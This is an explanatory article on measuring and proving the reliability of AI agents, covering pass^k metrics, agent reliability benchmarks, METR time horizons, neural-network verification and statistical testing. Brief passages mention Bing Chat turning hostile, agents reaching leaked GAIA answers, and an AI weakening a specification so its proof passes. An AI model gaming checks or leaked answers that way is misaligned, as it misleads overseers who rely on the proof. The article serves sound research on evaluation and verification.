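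$$\text{pass@}k = \operatorname{mean}_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \operatorname{mean}_i\big[p_i^k\big].$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. The erratic agent has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or about 43%, whereas the patchy agent's is 90%. The order reverses for pass@8, which is almost 100% for the erratic agent and still 90% for the patchy one. An agent with a 90% average can have a pass^8 anywhere from about 43% to 90%.

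Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, squaring 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.64 for pass^2, but this method overstates pass^2 on average. The usual unbiased estimate is the fraction of all pairs of runs in which both succeeded, which here is six out of ten, or 0.6.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions, run automatic tests on each and keep one that works. The shop has no such test for refunds, and each decision takes effect at once, so pass^k suits it better. Retries can even harm the shop. If an erratic agent wrongly accepts a worn coat 10% of the time, a customer who submits the same claim eight times has a 57% chance of getting a refund.

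With the patchy agent, some customers never get their refund however often they ask. But its failures form a pattern. If it fails only on gift orders, the shop can send those to staff and let the agent handle the rest.

The difference also affects whether repeating a run helps. Suppose the shop runs the agent three times on each request and takes the majority decision. If the runs are independent, the erratic agent's success rate rises from 90% to 97.2%. The patchy agent stays at 90%, since it makes the same mistake all three times. On a request where an agent has a 40% chance of being right, voting lowers the chance to about 35%. Voting makes an agent more consistent, but it improves decisions only on requests the agent already gets right more than half the time.

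### How errors build up within a task

A single task can involve many steps, such as searches, tool calls and messages. If each step succeeds independently with probability $s$, and one error ruins the task, then a task with $n$ steps succeeds with probability $s^n$. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.99% of steps right.

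This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine errors in ten has an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step and completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. If it fixes only half of its errors, it completes about 61%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that transcripts of failed runs suggested models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

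An agent can repair an error only if it notices the error and can still undo it. The refund agent can rerun a database search that returned nothing, but it may be unable to recover money it has paid out. This is a good reason to put checks before irreversible steps. Pan and colleagues recommend human confirmation for irreversible actions until the controls have proved effective in use.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the agent misunderstands 1% of tasks from the start, gets every step of those wrong, and makes no errors elsewhere. Its per-step success rate is still 99%, but it now completes 99% of the 100-step tasks. One error can also lead to more. Rabanser and colleagues cite the 2023 preview of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which invented facts and became argumentative or hostile in long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

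Having one agent check another helps less when the two tend to fail on the same cases. If an agent makes a wrong decision 10% of the time and a reviewing agent normally misses 10% of wrong decisions, only 1% of all decisions are wrong and go uncaught, provided the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error. If both agents run on the same model and share its blind spots, the figure could be close to 10%. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently.

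### Fifteen models on twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues ran the most detailed test of agent reliability so far. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refund requests, with a database and a written policy, so it closely resembles the shop's problem. The team used 26 of its airline tasks.

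Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model had an adjustable temperature, the team set it to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word. Answers can still vary at this setting, for example because the load on the provider's servers affects the order of calculations.

They then changed the conditions. In one test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Another test injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. A third renamed fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agents rated their own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for rule violations. All this produced twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

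| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Five runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, distribution | The agent uses the same mix of actions each time |
| Consistency | Trajectory, sequence | The agent takes those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy survives tool failures |
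| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy survives changed formats and names |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy survives rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks rated 80% confident succeed about 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and outcome is small |
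| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | The violations that occur are mild |

Outcome consistency is the average of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. With true success rates in place of $\hat p$, the erratic agent scores 0.64 and the patchy agent scores 1. The measure carries the same information as pass^2 once the average success rate $a$ is known, because

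$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}2 = a - \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - C),$$

where $C$ is outcome consistency. This gives 0.81 for the erratic agent and 0.90 for the patchy one. Five runs are few, however. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score zero, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because some tasks come out lopsided by luck.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges aren't directly comparable because robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent and has little room to grow.

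Consistency was a weak point. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run, and they chose similar actions in each run but in a different order. Costs also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. The least accurate agent on Princeton's list has one of the higher outcome consistency scores, 0.80, because it keeps failing the same tasks.

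On robustness, most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed, while scores for rephrased instructions ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but have trouble with rewording. One reason may be that the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. With these retries, a fault would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls.

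Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) report a different pattern in *Consistency as a Testable Property*. They tested agents on programming, data transformation and function calling, and found that agents which tolerated rephrased prompts were brittle when the task environment changed. Their changes were more substantial than renaming a field. In one, the agent had to retrieve the description of a software bug from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. The two results are compatible if agents can easily handle a renamed field but have difficulty when the information is moved somewhere else.

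Predictability improved in one respect, as newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, gave confidence ratings closer to their real success rates. But on GAIA they were no better than older models at predicting which tasks they would fail, and some were worse. Except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, models gained no more on τ-bench from discarding their lowest-confidence answers than from discarding answers at random. Most of these agents' ratings would therefore give a shop little help in deciding which refunds to send to staff.

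Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

Errors in the benchmarks affected some of these results. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26. Restricting the test to those tasks raised accuracy, and it improved predictability and safety for almost every agent, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

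The final version of the paper corrects two problems in the preprint. According to Princeton, the preprint's formula gave an outcome consistency of zero to any task without a unanimous result. On GAIA, some agents could also open a file containing the answers or find copies of them online. The preprint's consistency scores are therefore out of date.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. It covers two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and uses a language model to judge safety. Running agents at zero temperature may make them look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy. The choice of measures is partly subjective. The τ-bench sample has only 26 tasks, so a single task changes a score by almost four percentage points. The finding that accuracy has grown faster than consistency seems fairly secure for these benchmarks, but findings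 of small differences between individual models are not.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Another set of measurements seems to show how quickly the length of task an agent can handle drops when people require it to succeed more than half the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, times human experts on software tasks and then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone.

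The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then halves with every additional $T_{50}$ of task length, like a radioactive sample, and

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

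The measured ratios are lower. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. On the original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The first published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 0.07. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then reported that correcting a modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the 80% horizon stayed the same, this would raise the ratio for Opus 4.6 to at most 0.09.

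These ratios are based on little data. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on an online forum, points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks that were one to four hours long, the range in which frontier models advanced during 2025. METR has since enlarged the suite, but *METR Benchmarking*, a page on the secondary site Metavert, still gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. METR itself calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

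The curve averages over tasks as well as runs, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.5 is dependable on every 27-minute task or has an even chance on every five-hour one. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each mixed task, its average would be 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of 0.4%.

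Differences between tasks can also explain the low ratios. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are clear, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are murky, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Within each group, the agent's failure rate per minute is constant, which gives a ratio of 0.32. But the combined success rate falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 97 minutes, which gives a ratio of 0.21.

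This problem affects a dispute about whether agents become less or more likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) found a constant failure rate implausible, partly because longer tasks also tend to be harder, and fitted a more flexible curve that suggested a declining rate. Ord accepted that conclusion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an accelerating failure rate, but its projections are hard to interpret. From a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, it projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, where plain multiplication gives 2%. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats task length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, instead of modelling a task as a chain of steps.

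Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR fits can't show whether the failure rate within tasks falls, stays constant or rises whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% one. Any of the three could have produced the same curve, given suitable differences between tasks. Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. If the failure rate is constant, doing a one-hour task twice without failing is as hard as doing a two-hour task once, so the pass^2 curve should match the ordinary curve at double the length.

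In METR's data, repeated success was easier than a constant failure rate predicts. Zhao cites an analysis of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant rate predicts four times shorter. For five frontier models on the original suite, Zhao's own estimates suggest that the failure rate is neither constant nor falling. On the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The pattern could mean that failures become more likely later in a task, or only that human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an agent. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out which.

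Few buyers would accept an 80% success rate for unattended work, but nobody publishes a time horizon for 99% success. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Would a capable enough system be reliable anyway?

Some people doubt that reliability needs separate attention. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and a confidence of 100% would be accurate every time. On this view, developers should make models more capable and reliability will follow.

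Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument only for perfectly accurate models. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two models can have equal accuracy even if one always fails on the same tasks, which engineers can identify and exclude, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model can also score well on a benchmark but lose accuracy when someone rephrases the questions.

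Their data support the objection more than this reply suggests. On Princeton's list, the six most accurate agents all have overall reliability scores of 0.84 or more, and the other nine all score 0.80 or less. Much of the gap comes from predictability, which the overall score measures with the Brier score, a metric that directly rewards accuracy. An agent that always claims 90% confidence has no insight into its own failures, but it would score 0.83 on predictability if it succeeded on 80% of tasks and 0.35 if it succeeded on 20%.

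Consistency is a better test of the objection, and it is only weakly linked to accuracy. An agent with 80.0% accuracy has a consistency score of 0.77, and one with 27.6% accuracy has 0.76. Three agents with accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8% have outcome consistency scores of 0.67, 0.55 and 0.73. More capable models do tend to fail less often, but a buyer can't tell from an accuracy figure whether a model will fail on the same tasks each time.

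Reliability matters more when a system acts on its own output than when a person reviews it first. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers have widely adopted coding assistants that make frequent mistakes, because they review the code before using it. A refund agent that is right 90% of the time could similarly be useful if it drafted decisions for staff to approve. If it paid customers directly, a shop with 1,000 requests a day would make about 100 wrong decisions daily, and if the agent were erratic, staff wouldn't know which decisions to check.

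## What can a formal proof about a learned system establish?

Tests estimate a system's failure rate, whereas a formal proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. Programs can already produce such proofs for some neural networks.

For a network that computes a function $f$, the verification problem is to decide whether

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

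where $X$ is a set of inputs and $Y$ a set of acceptable outputs. Verification tools usually look for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If a tool can show that no counterexample exists, the requirement holds throughout $X$.

The most common requirement is robustness around a single input. Suppose a network labels a photograph $x_0$ "cat". It should keep that label for every image whose colour values each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$:

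$$f_{\text{cat}}(x) > f_j(x) \ \text{ for every other label } j, \ \text{ whenever } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon = 1/255$, each colour value can move by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and each can go down, stay or go up, so there are up to $3^{3072}$ altered images, or about $10^{1465}$. Testers could never try them all, but a proof can cover them. The proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same cat from another angle. If the original photograph shows a dog, the proof establishes only that the network gives every altered image the same wrong label.

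### A small proof by hand

Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

$$y = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

The requirement is that $y$ is always positive. A person can see that the two ReLU terms add up to $|x|$, so $y$ is never below 0.5. In a large network nobody can spot such shortcuts, so tools instead calculate limits layer by layer, which is called bound propagation.

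The simplest version keeps an interval for each quantity. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so $y \ge 1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. This bound is correct, but it doesn't settle whether $y$ can be negative. It is loose because the intervals treat the two terms as independent, even though the first reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$.

Splitting the inputs at $x = 0$ solves the problem. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1, so $y \ge 0.5$. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and again $y \ge 0.5$. The two halves cover every input, so the proof is complete.

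This is an example of branch and bound. In a larger network, the tool can split an input's range or consider separately the cases where a single ReLU is active (passes its input on) and inactive (outputs zero). It sets aside every piece on which the bound proves the requirement and keeps splitting the others. It also tries individual inputs. If the constant in the example were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the bound on each half would be −0.1, and trying $x = 1$ would produce a counterexample.

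Better bounds reduce the need to split. Between −1 and 1, the straight line $(z+1)/2$ is never below $\text{ReLU}(z)$. Using this line for both terms gives

$$y \;\ge\; 1.5 - \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{-x+1}{2} \;=\; 0.5,$$

which proves the requirement in one step. The lines preserve the fact that one term rises as the other falls. In deeper networks, though, the gaps between the lines and the true values can build up from layer to layer, and the tool may have to split after all.

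A method that only calculates bounds is incomplete, meaning it can stop without an answer, as the interval method did at −0.5. A complete method always reaches a yes or a no, given enough time. PyRAT, for example, is complete for ReLU networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

### The cost of proofs, and the aircraft networks

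Verification can take a very long time. Once a tool has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But $n$ ReLUs have $2^n$ combinations of states, so 30 ReLUs have more than a billion. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

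The worst case is often avoidable, because many ReLUs have only one possible state for the inputs being checked. If $x$ ran from 0.2 to 1 in the example, the first ReLU would always be active and the second always inactive, so there would be nothing to split. A smaller set of inputs usually leaves fewer ReLUs that could be in either state.

The computation needed to verify a network also depends on how the network is written. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more undecided ReLUs. The new network is as reliable and robust as the original but harder to verify.

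Katz and colleagues designed their algorithm, Reluplex, to delay splitting for as long as possible. It temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output and repairs them one at a time, splitting only occasionally. They tested it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier specialised tools had worked only on very small networks, for example with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

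The ACAS Xu networks take in information about the aircraft and a nearby intruder, such as speed and course, and advise whether to turn. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course. These requirements are more useful than robustness around a single input, because they cover ranges of flight situations and specify the right advice. Engineers could write them down because each network has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. Nobody can write a similar definition of all the photographs that show a cat. The proofs don't show that the sensors are accurate or that the aircraft will turn in time, because they cover only the networks' advice.

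In the original work, verification took from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task.

### What verification tools could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for such tools, and 13 took part in 2026 on hardware of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored zero. α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with straight-line bounds, as in the example, won. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

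The benchmark designers chose tasks that the tools could solve or almost solve, and participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, so we can't conclude that the tools can verify 94% of the networks people use. The designers removed the easiest proofs from one benchmark of image classifiers with a few million parameters each, and the winner solved 160 of its 200 tasks.

Proofs were much harder to get than counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting, found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of this difference arose because easy proofs were removed from some benchmarks. But proofs are also harder because they have to account for every input, while one bad input is enough for a counterexample.

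The benchmarks below show the range of sizes.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Numbers per input | Requirement | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is right across regions of flight situations | 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a sentence keep its label | 1,080 |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A controller never leaves the safe states | 12 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives changes of 1/255 | 200 |
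| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 |

VGG16 makes the tools look closer to modern AI than they are, because it is an older image classifier and some of its tasks involve changes to only a single pixel, which is a very small set of inputs. The vision transformers are a better comparison, because language models are also transformers. However, their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with two and three layers, and the models label only about 60% of images correctly. Even the early language model BERT is more than 4,000 times larger than either of them, and today's frontier models are much larger than BERT. Frontier models also produce an answer over many passes, each of which depends on the last. Researchers have started working on GPT-style models, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint on this, *ZonoGPT*,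 but no benchmark in the competition comes near a frontier language model.

Text poses obstacles besides size. The safeNLP benchmark contains small classifiers that recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to turn them into points in a 30-dimensional space. They drew the smallest box around those points, and a verification tool has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. A shop could do the same with refund messages about worn coats. But the proof covers neither the language model that produced the points nor a new wording that lands outside the box, and a fraudster would look for such a wording.

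Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One benchmark includes two classifiers trained this way, one wider than the other. The narrower one labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% of images that the label is correct and stays the same under changes of 2/255. The wider one is more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool proved this for only 60.3% of images. The wider network may still be at least as robust, because the tool ran out of time on 14.3% of its images and 6.6% of the narrower one's. The true shares of correct and robust labels could therefore be as high as 74.6% and 72.6%, respectively.

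The proofs depend on the tools being correct. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from one of the leading tools and one from the winner. A false claim of proof comes to light only if somebody finds a counterexample, so the organisers include some tasks with answers known in advance. In the longer term, they want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the rounding can depend on the software and the order of calculations. An input very close to a boundary may therefore meet the requirement in the mathematical model but violate it on a real machine. The organisers judged every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't remove the difference between the model and the machine.

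### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty in order to handle larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method builds a new classifier on top of an existing network. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If $p$ is above one half, the new classifier's label stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

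$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody knows $p$ exactly. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.993$ with 99.9% confidence, and with $\sigma = 0.25$ the guaranteed radius is about 0.62. The guarantee therefore covers changing all 3,072 values by 1/255, which is a change of size 0.22. But up to one such guarantee in 1,000 could be wrong. Using 100,000 copies would raise the radius only to about 0.95.

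Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it can work on networks far too large for branch and bound. But each decision takes many runs of the network, the noise usually lowers accuracy, and the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It is also unclear what a small amount of noise would mean for the word "unworn".

Other tools make similar compromises. Kaulen and colleagues describe a statistical method in the NNV tool that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a requirement as proven if it finds no violation. On a benchmark of image generators in 2026, it gave 19 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, and the penalties made its score negative.

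### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some people argue that verifying advanced AI is logically impossible, and one of their arguments starts from undecidability. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The same is true of most interesting questions about software with unlimited memory, as Donaldson (2026) explains in a personal account of his work on verification. Suppose a checker could decide for every agent whether it will ever overpay a refund. Someone could give it an agent that first runs some program $Q$ and then overpays. That agent overpays exactly when $Q$ stops, so the checker could also decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

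This rules out a checker that is right about every agent, but not a proof about one particular agent, such as one whose payments all pass through the shop's refund limit. A checker can also answer "don't know", and the shop can reject any agent that gets this answer. For a single pass through a ReLU network, the question is decidable because there are finitely many cases, though there may be far too many to work through.

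The other argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproven. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies a related idea to verifying that an AI system complies with a policy. Let $x$ be a string that records an input, the system's output and the policy, and let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. Hasan proves that for any sound verifier, once $n$ is large enough, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "$x$ complies with the policy and $K(x) > n$".

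If such a statement were provable, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of one, then print the $x$ it mentions. The program would need a fixed number of bits plus roughly $\log n$ bits to store $n$, a total that is less than $n$ when $n$ is large. So $K(x)$ would be less than $n$, and the proven statement would be false.

Hasan's proof doesn't support the conclusion that no verifier can certify all complex cases that comply with a policy. The unprovable statement combines a claim about complexity with a claim about compliance, and the contradiction comes entirely from the claim about complexity, which Gregory Chaitin had already shown to be unprovable in 1974. Suppose a customer sends a message of a million random characters, and the policy is that no refund may exceed the price of the order. The message's complexity, $K(x)$, is then enormous, but anyone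 can prove compliance by comparing the refund with the price. The limit does apply to some other policies, such as sending customers only code that will never delete a file. Some programs will comply with that policy although a given verifier can't prove it.

Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof to each output, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. This is good advice, but it doesn't get around incompleteness. If an action is allowed but the verifier's rules can't prove that it is, the system will have no proof to attach and the verifier will block the action. In a shop that used such a system for refunds, some customers who were entitled to a refund would have to wait for a member of staff.

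So neither theorem prevents people from designing particular systems to be provable, and this has worked for some small learned systems. In the cersyve benchmark, a tool must prove that a controller will always keep a system in safe states if it starts in one, or find a counterexample. Such a proof covers any number of steps, as long as the model of the physical system is right. Three tools solved all 12 tasks, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. However, these systems have only two to six variables, and engineers can say exactly which states are safe.

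### Proofs about plans and actions

A proof about an agent doesn't have to involve the weights of its model. It can instead cover the actions that the agent proposes to take. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, define a plan as a finite list of actions and a safety property as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. A shop might require the agent to check a customer's identity before it pays a refund:

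$$\neg\,\text{pay} \;\; \mathsf{W} \;\; \text{check}.$$

The symbol $\mathsf{W}$ means that no payment may happen before the identity check, even if the check never happens. A simple program can test a list of actions against this rule. The plan "look up the order, pay, check identity" fails at the second step. The program tests only the actions, so the language model's size makes no difference.

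Plans with branches are harder to verify, for example when the agent will do one thing if a tool responds and another if it times out. A program called a model checker can explore every situation that might arise, but the number of situations can double with each additional yes-or-no fact.

A language model's answers vary between runs, so a proof about one plan doesn't cover the next. The shop would have to check every plan before the agent carries it out, or check each action as it happens. Dantas and colleagues consider the second approach, runtime monitoring, the most mature way of enforcing safety rules. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and blocking unsafe actions can leave many tasks unfinished.

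The shop's own refund limit has this weakness. If the rule only caps each payment at the price of the order, the agent can pay the full price twice. The rule should apply to the total of all payments for an order, so the code needs a record of earlier payments. As with the faulty return scanner, the agent can also satisfy the formula and still pay a stranger if the identity tool wrongly returns "confirmed".

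Someone also has to translate the written policy into a formula, which language models have done poorly. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A model might mistranslate "within 30 days of delivery" as "within 30 days of the order". A tool could then prove that the agent follows the mistranslated rule, even though customers with slow deliveries would lose their refunds.

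These numbers are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest possible rating to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims, because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. They found no system with a formally grounded guarantee that covers an agent's whole task.

### When AI writes the proofs

For most of the history of formal verification, writing the proof took a huge amount of work. With a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person writes an argument in a formal language and a program checks it. Donaldson cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. After its developers added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

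Donaldson believes this changed with the frontier models of late 2025. He had never used Lean, but with the help of AI he quickly completed a sizeable proof about the random generation of data. This is one expert's experience, not a controlled comparison. But there is good reason to expect AI to do well at this work, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. If a model writes nine bad proofs and one good one, the checker rejects the nine, so nobody has to trust the model.

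AI may help less with automatic methods that search through cases because, as Donaldson points out, even a clever language model can't reduce the number of possible states. But it can help people build better tools. A two-person team using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, built Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It solved 3,108 tasks in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers list no incorrect results for it. These results are strong evidence from testing that Vibecheck is correct, but they don't prove it.

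Donaldson and his colleagues plan to use AI to build verified software for running language models, in a project called Keystone. The requirement is unusually clear because a transformer computes its next piece of text as an exact mathematical function of its weights and the text so far. A proof could establish that the software computes this function correctly, but not that the function makes good decisions.

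As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the harder part. A checker accepts any valid proof of the statement it receives, even if the statement is useless. For example, an agent that refuses every refund satisfies the specification "The agent never refunds more than the price of the order". Adding that the agent must refund every entitled customer brings back the problem of defining "unused". If an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, it might also weaken a definition until the statement can be proved, and the checker would still accept the proof.

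Donaldson therefore recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, including on randomly generated cases. His group did something similar for SPIR-V, a language used in programming graphics processors, whose rules were ambiguous and partly wrong. They wrote a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the official text, the existing test suites, a validation tool and the judgement of engineers. Whenever two of these conflicted, at least one contained a mistake, which the group then fixed. A shop could test its formal refund policy in the same way, by running it on last year's requests and checking every case where the result differs from the staff's decision.

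## How much can testing establish?

Nobody has a formal definition of "unused", so the shop can't prove that its refund agent makes the right decisions and has to rely on tests. Suppose the insurer wants evidence that the agent gets fewer than 1 decision in 10,000 wrong. The best possible test result is a series of decisions without a mistake, and the shop needs to know how long that series must be.

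### The rule of three

If the agent fails each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs, it completes $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 46,000 at 99%.

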